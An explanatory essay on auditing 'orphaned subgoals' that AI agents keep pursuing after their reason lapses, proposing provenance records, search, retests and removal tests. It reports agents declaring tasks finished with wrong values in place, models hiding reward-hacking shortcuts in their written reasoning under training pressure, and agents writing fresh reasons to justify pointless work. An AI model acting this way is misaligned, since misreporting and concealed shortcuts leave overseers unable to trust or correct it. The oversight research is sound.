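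The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of truth. In the first experiment, the true note came from the user and also supplied the answer, while the false history presented the value as the agent's own action. The two reports in the second experiment also differed in content. Pakhomov and colleagues wrote the edits themselves and didn't test the summaries that real scaffolds produce. But such mismatches do occur without interference. In 393 of the 1,350 runs that supplied the first set of moments, the agent declared the task finished while a wrong value was still in place, and its history confirmed that value as set.

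If the coding agent drops S3 after renting a server, its history should therefore record that the maintenance was cancelled, that nobody needs the mirror and that the rental is still running. This record can still be short. In 120 runs with GPT-5 on changed tasks, Chowdhury kept the work already done and varied the history the agent received. The agent passed 52 per cent of the tasks with only a statement of what was done and what remained, but 11 per cent with the full message history, which was no better than after a restart.

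## Audits that could find orphaned subgoals

The short statement that helped the agent in Chowdhury's test listed what was done and what remained. Finding orphaned subgoals also requires knowing why each remaining item is on the list. An audit checks all of an agent's subgoals together. A person or a separate program runs it, so it doesn't depend on the agent noticing a problem.

### The record for each subgoal

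An auditor needs six pieces of information about each subgoal. Some of them fit W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard vocabulary for describing where things came from. It has entities (such as a file or an idea), activities (things that happen over time) and agents (people or programs with some responsibility). The table shows the record for S3, the mirror site, at the start of the library example.

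| Field | Entry for S3 | Closest PROV-DM term |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | (1) S2; (2) T | none |
| Reason | (1) replacing the key takes the main site offline; (2) so does Thursday's maintenance | none |
| Assumptions | (1) no other server offers the downloads; (2) the same, and the company's maintenance notice still stands | the notice is an entity that the agent used |
| Created by | the coding agent, for the release manager | attribution and delegation |
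| Last checked | Tuesday at 9 a.m., on the company's status page | an activity that used an entity |
| Drop when | both reasons have failed, or the release is out | none |

The gaps have a common cause. W3C put the names of its relations in the past tense because they describe what happened, "as opposed to what may or will happen", but a purpose is about the future. The standard defines a plan as a set of steps that someone intends to take to achieve some goals, but it doesn't specify how to represent those goals. Developers can extend the vocabulary, so they could add a relation meaning "serves".

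The auditor can use the "created by" field to find out whom to ask. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, recommend keeping the graph of who passed authority to whom separate from the graph of where content came from. If the coding agent created a subgoal after reading on a web page that every project should have two mirrors, the content graph would show that the subgoal came from the page, and the authority graph would show that nobody with authority had asked for it. Surapani and colleagues also want people to be able to trace every consequential action to a human, confirm that it stayed within what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably allow all three.

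### What agents record today

In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review 71 works on tracing what agents do and describe nine relations between items in a trace. For example, one item can support or contradict another, trigger a step, or influence how the agent carried it out. None of the nine links a step to the goal it serves. They would add a tenth only if some question needs it and no existing relation covers it. A "serves" relation seems to qualify, because two runs could have the same inputs, steps and outputs even though the agent built the mirror for the key replacement in one and for the maintenance in the other.

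They also classify links by how they came to exist. The software running the agent emits "instrumented" links automatically, a person or model works out "inferred" links afterwards, and the agent reports "declared" links, which are the weakest. In the record for S3, the software can supply the times and the creator, but the agent has to declare the parent, the reason and the condition for dropping S3, so the fields that matter most for finding orphaned subgoals are the least reliable.

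Ordinary logs contain even less. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentTrails* that these logs rarely include explicit dependencies, so their system reconstructs them. If one tool call returns a file name and a later call uses it, the system links the two. It keeps weaker matches, such as shared search terms, as candidates for a language model to review. To test the system, Wu and colleagues have labelled 234 links in ten logs by hand, but they haven't finished the evaluation.

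*Always-On Agents* treats task lists, like permissions and passwords, as stored state that can authorise later actions. For each stored item, it suggests asking what allows the item to influence an action, who may use it, whether anyone can revise it, where it came from, whether its effects can be undone, and whether it is evidence or a commitment. The works it covers focus more on accumulating and retrieving such items than on governing them or giving them up.

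### Searching downward from the top goals

These records give the parent, belief and assumptions for each justification, so a program can start from the current top goals, follow every valid justification downward, and flag the subgoals it never reaches.

```
find_orphans(top_goals, justifications, pursued):
    reached = copy of top_goals
    queue = copy of top_goals
    while queue is not empty:
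        p = take the next goal from queue
        if p is already achieved: skip it
        for each justification (p, b, A) of any goal g:
            if g is not in reached, and b and all of A hold:
                add g to reached and to queue
    return the goals in pursued that are not in reached
```

In the library example with the loop, S3 and S4 are each a reason for the other. Suppose the key never leaked and the company has cancelled the maintenance. The program starts at T and reaches S1, because the release still needs the review. It doesn't reach S3 from T, because B2 is false. It doesn't reach S2 from S1, because B1 is false. The queue is now empty. Since the program reached neither S3 nor S4, it never processes the two justifications in the loop, so the two subgoals can't justify each other.

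| Situation | Goals reached, in order | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Start | T, S1, S3, S2, S4 | none |
| The key never leaked | T, S1, S3, S4 | S2 |
| The maintenance is off too | T, S1 | S2, S3, S4 |

The result matches a truth maintenance system's rule of well-founded support. The search examines each reason at most once, so it takes at most 2,000 steps for 1,000 subgoals with two reasons each. Checking whether the conditions hold takes far longer.

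Often the auditor won't know whether a condition holds, so it can run the search twice, first treating unknown conditions as true and then as false. Suppose the key never leaked and nobody has confirmed the maintenance. The first run flags only S2, and the second flags S2, S3 and S4. S3 and S4 therefore both depend on the maintenance, which the hosting company can confirm or rule out.

Henry Baker and Carl Hewitt described this idea in *The Incremental Garbage Collection of Processes* (1977). They considered programs that try several methods at once and take the first answer, which leaves the other processes working needlessly. They proposed storing the goal structure in memory so that a garbage collector could find which processes were still doing useful work and free the rest for other tasks.

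The program wrongly flags a useful subgoal if the agent didn't record the link to its reason, which often happens when the reason turns up late. It misses an orphaned subgoal if the agent recorded a link that was never valid. It also can't flag work that the agent never listed as a subgoal, so the auditor should compare the list with the agent's tool calls.

To find missing links, engineers of safety-critical software trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and each piece of code back to a requirement. The aviation standard DO-178C also allows requirements that don't trace to a higher one, but someone has to justify them and pass them to the people who assess the aircraft's safety. An auditor could handle flagged subgoals in the same way, by asking whoever created each one to supply the missing link or confirm that the agent can drop it.

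### Retesting the recorded conditions

A condition retest determines which conditions hold, which the search requires as input. The auditor checks each recorded belief and assumption against its source and lists the justifications that have gone stale. For B2, the auditor rereads the company's status page. Asking the agent's model whether the maintenance is still on would be a poor substitute, since the models in the STALE benchmark often relied on outdated memories.

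A retest alone would find no problem with S4, because a mirror still needs a host, so the retest's results have to go into the downward search. A retest also misses any assumption nobody wrote down, such as the assumption that the company won't move the maintenance to another week.

Some conditions have no source to go back to. In that case, the auditor can use an expiry date, a method from early computer networks. Nelson (1981), in *Remote Procedure Call*, dealt with programs that ask another computer to run a procedure and then crash. The procedure may carry on for a caller that no longer exists, and Nelson called such a computation an orphan. He compared three remedies:

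- Extermination: the caller keeps a list of the computers it has called and, after recovering from a crash, uses it to stop any orphans.
- Expiration: each call gets a limited time and has to ask for more.
- Reincarnation: after a crash the network begins a new period, and computers stop work left over from earlier ones. A gentler version first looks for the owner.

In *Remote Procedure Call*, the caller makes sure the other computer is on the list before starting the call. An agent should likewise record a helper before delegating a subgoal to it. If the agent delegates first and crashes before recording the helper, nobody will tell the helper to stop.

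Expiration suits subgoals when news that their reason no longer holds might never arrive. S4 could lapse on Thursday night unless someone renews it. But if any goal could renew any other, S3 and S4 could renew each other indefinitely. Renewals therefore have to start at a top goal and pass down to its subgoals, as in the search.

Nelson's orphans were also easier to define than orphaned subgoals, because a caller has either crashed or it hasn't. Someone has to judge whether a release still needs a mirror.

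### Removing a subgoal to see what breaks

An auditor can also remove a subgoal and check whether the agent could still achieve its goals. This removal test needs a planner, or a copy of the agent's environment to rerun the task in. After the discovery about the key, the auditor removes S2 and finds that the library still passes its review, so it flags S2.

An auditor can test what a step depended on by removing an item and replaying the run. Wang, Zhang and colleagues consider this one of the main ways to establish such dependence. A log may show that a helper sent a message, but not whether the outcome would have been different without it.

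The auditor has to check how removing a subgoal affects the top goals as well as its parent. If it only checks whether S3 can succeed without S4, it will find that S3 can't, and S4 will pass the audit even though nobody needs the mirror.

Two subgoals can also be each other's backup. If the agent is setting up two mirrors, the release still succeeds with only one, so the test flags both subgoals. Dropping both would leave the project with no mirror, so the auditor should drop one flagged subgoal at a time and test again after each.

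Precautions are the hardest subgoals to audit. Suppose a precaution prevents a failure in one run out of 50. If the auditor replays the task 20 times without it, the probability that every replay succeeds is 0.98²⁰, or about two-thirds, so the auditor would usually conclude that the precaution was unnecessary. On most days, the same test would find that Yudkowsky's travellers, who always leave half an hour early, didn't need to.

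### Asking a second model for the reason

In a blind explanation, a second model receives the top goals, the current facts and the subgoal, but not the stored reason or the agent's reasoning. It outputs either a reason the agent might need the subgoal or "no reason found". The auditor then compares this output with the record.

| Second model's answer | What it may mean | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
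| the recorded reason | the reason is plausible | retests its conditions |
| a different reason | the agent missed a link, or the second model made one up | checks it before recording it |
| no reason | the subgoal is orphaned, or its reason depends on something the second model can't see | asks whoever created it |

Language models can produce a reason for almost anything. Asked why the installation guide should be translated into German, a model might well answer that it would help German users install the library. That would be a sensible reason in some projects, but nobody in this one wants the guide translated for that purpose.

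The auditor can measure this tendency by including subgoals that it knows are pointless. Suppose 100 of the agent's 1,000 subgoals are orphaned, and the second model finds a reason for 95 per cent of useful subgoals and 60 per cent of pointless ones. It would find a reason for 855 useful subgoals and 60 orphaned ones, so an explained subgoal would have a 6.6 per cent chance of being orphaned, down from 10 per cent. It would find no reason for 45 useful subgoals and 40 orphaned ones, so an unexplained subgoal would have a 47 per cent chance. With these invented figures, the auditor would have good grounds to look more closely at the 85 unexplained subgoals, but would learn little from the model finding a reason.

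### Adding up the wasted effort

One orphaned subgoal that runs for a week may be a worse problem than ten that end within a minute. An effort count adds up the time, tool calls and money the agent used on each subgoal after its last valid chain to a top goal broke. The auditor finds when the chain broke by repeating the downward search on earlier versions of the records.

Suppose the agent already knows that the key never leaked. The company cancels the maintenance at 10 a.m. on Wednesday and its email reaches the agent at 11, but the agent keeps working on S3 and S4 until 5 p.m. at $8 an hour. The orphaned effort comes to $56. The agent spent $8 of that before the email arrived, which only faster notice would have saved, and the other $48 afterward.

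The count has the same errors as the search it relies on, and it also requires a record of which tool calls belong to which subgoal. If there is no such record, a reconstruction like that of Wu and colleagues may help. In one of their examples, several runs of an agent analysed the same genetic data, and the lower-scoring runs included extra calls that lay off the main path from the data to the result. Wu and colleagues suggest these calls as candidates for pruning. But a call off the main path can still be useful, such as a security check that finds nothing and so adds nothing to the final file.

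Effort is also a poor measure of harm, because signing a year's hosting contract takes only one call.

### Planting orphaned subgoals to measure an audit

To measure how well an audit works, researchers need subgoals that they know are orphaned. They can create these by letting the agent adopt a subgoal for a good reason and then removing that reason, for instance with an email cancelling the maintenance. This is better than adding pointless tasks to the agent's list, because many real orphaned subgoals were useful once. The researchers should also include some subgoals that have two reasons and remove only one, to check that the audit leaves those subgoals alone.

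Suppose researchers deliberately orphan 20 of an agent's 200 subgoals, and an audit flags 24 subgoals, including 15 of those 20. The audit's precision is the share of flagged subgoals that are orphaned, and its recall is the share of orphaned subgoals that it flags.

1. Counting only the planted ones, precision is 15/24, or 62.5 per cent, and recall is 15/20, or 75 per cent.
2. The agent may have orphaned subgoals of its own. The researchers examine the other nine flagged subgoals and find that three really are orphaned. Precision rises to 18/24, or 75 per cent.
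3. The audit may have missed some of these too. The researchers examine a random third of the 171 unplanted subgoals that it didn't flag, and find one orphaned, which suggests about three in all. The estimated total is then 20 + 3 + 3 = 26, and recall falls to 18/26, or 69 per cent.

The audit wrongly flagged 6 of the 174 valid subgoals, or 3.4 per cent. Orphaned subgoals may be much rarer in ordinary use. If 20 of 1,000 subgoals were orphaned, the same audit would find about 14 of them and wrongly flag about 34 valid ones, so its precision would drop to 29 per cent. An agent that automatically dropped every flagged subgoal would then lose more than two useful ones for each orphaned one it removed, so the audit should only prompt a review.

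Researchers would have to build the test cases themselves. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found no benchmark that covers the whole chain of provenance in an agent's run, let alone one with subgoals that have lost their purpose.

### When the written reason is not the real one

A language model may write down a reason that isn't what led it to adopt the subgoal. The coding agent might set up a mirror because many projects in its training data had one, and then record Thursday's maintenance as the reason. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets out conditions for trusting such explanations. The written steps must affect the conclusion. If someone can freely change a step without changing the conclusion, the step mattered little. The steps must also include everything important that led to the conclusion.

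Models often fail the second condition. In a common test, researchers add a hint to a question. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews this work and cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models mentioned the hint in less than 20 per cent of the cases where they relied on it. Reasoning models still do better than other models. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), a model can also appear faithful but be hard to monitor because it leaves out key factors.

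*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reviews research finding that written reasoning influences the answer more when the problem needs a lot of computation and when developers have tuned the model for reasoning. A one-line reason for a subgoal takes hardly any computation, so it may be among the less reliable kinds of explanation. However, the hint tests used questions with a single answer and don't measure how often the reasons for subgoals are false.

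For the downward search, the objection matters less than it seems to, because a subgoal is warranted if a valid reason for it exists, whatever led the agent to adopt it. If maintenance is due on Thursday, the release needs the mirror. But if the maintenance is cancelled, and the written reason wasn't what led the agent to build the mirror, the agent may carry on with it and write a new reason. An auditor should therefore keep the old reasons, with their dates, in a log that the agent can't edit. One replacement may be legitimate, because second reasons often turn up late. If the agent finds a third reason for the mirror just after the second one fails, someone should investigate.

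Training can make written reasons less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents Google's safety work on that model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that Google analysed to estimate what happens when training puts pressure on a model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended) that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of the run to 36.4 per cent at the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. If those signs reflect the number of shortcuts, the model took about four times as many unmentioned ones at the end as at the start.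 In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

Developers can also accidentally expose written reasoning to this pressure. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that about 8 per cent of Claude Mythos's written reasoning had been visible to the program that scored it in training. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

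Training an agent to pass these audits could teach it to justify orphaned subgoals instead of dropping them. If the agent loses points whenever a subgoal has no valid reason on record, it can avoid the penalty by dropping the subgoal or by writing a better reason, and writing a better reason is usually easier. Developers should therefore keep audit results that depend on written reasons out of the training signal.

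The audits differ in how much they depend on those reasons. All five are still proposals when applied to subgoals, but researchers have tested related methods on language-model agents.

| Audit | Does it use the written reason? | Closest test on language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Downward search | yes, for every link | Tether's search, on stored verification results |
| Condition retest | yes, to know what to check, but the check itself is independent | DeepRewind's triggers, on research conclusions |
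| Removal test | no | the removal and replay methods that Wang, Zhang and colleagues review, on steps and failures |
| Blind explanation | only in the final comparison | none |
| Effort count | yes, through the search | the off-path calls that Wu and colleagues found, without a measure of waste |

The removal test needs too much computation to run on every subgoal, but an auditor could use it to check the written reasons. The auditor would run the search on every subgoal, then apply the removal test to a random sample of those the search cleared. If 6 out of 60 made no difference to any top goal, up to a tenth of the cleared subgoals might have a reason that looks valid but isn't. Some of the six could be precautions or backups, so a person would have to look at each one before the agent dropped it.
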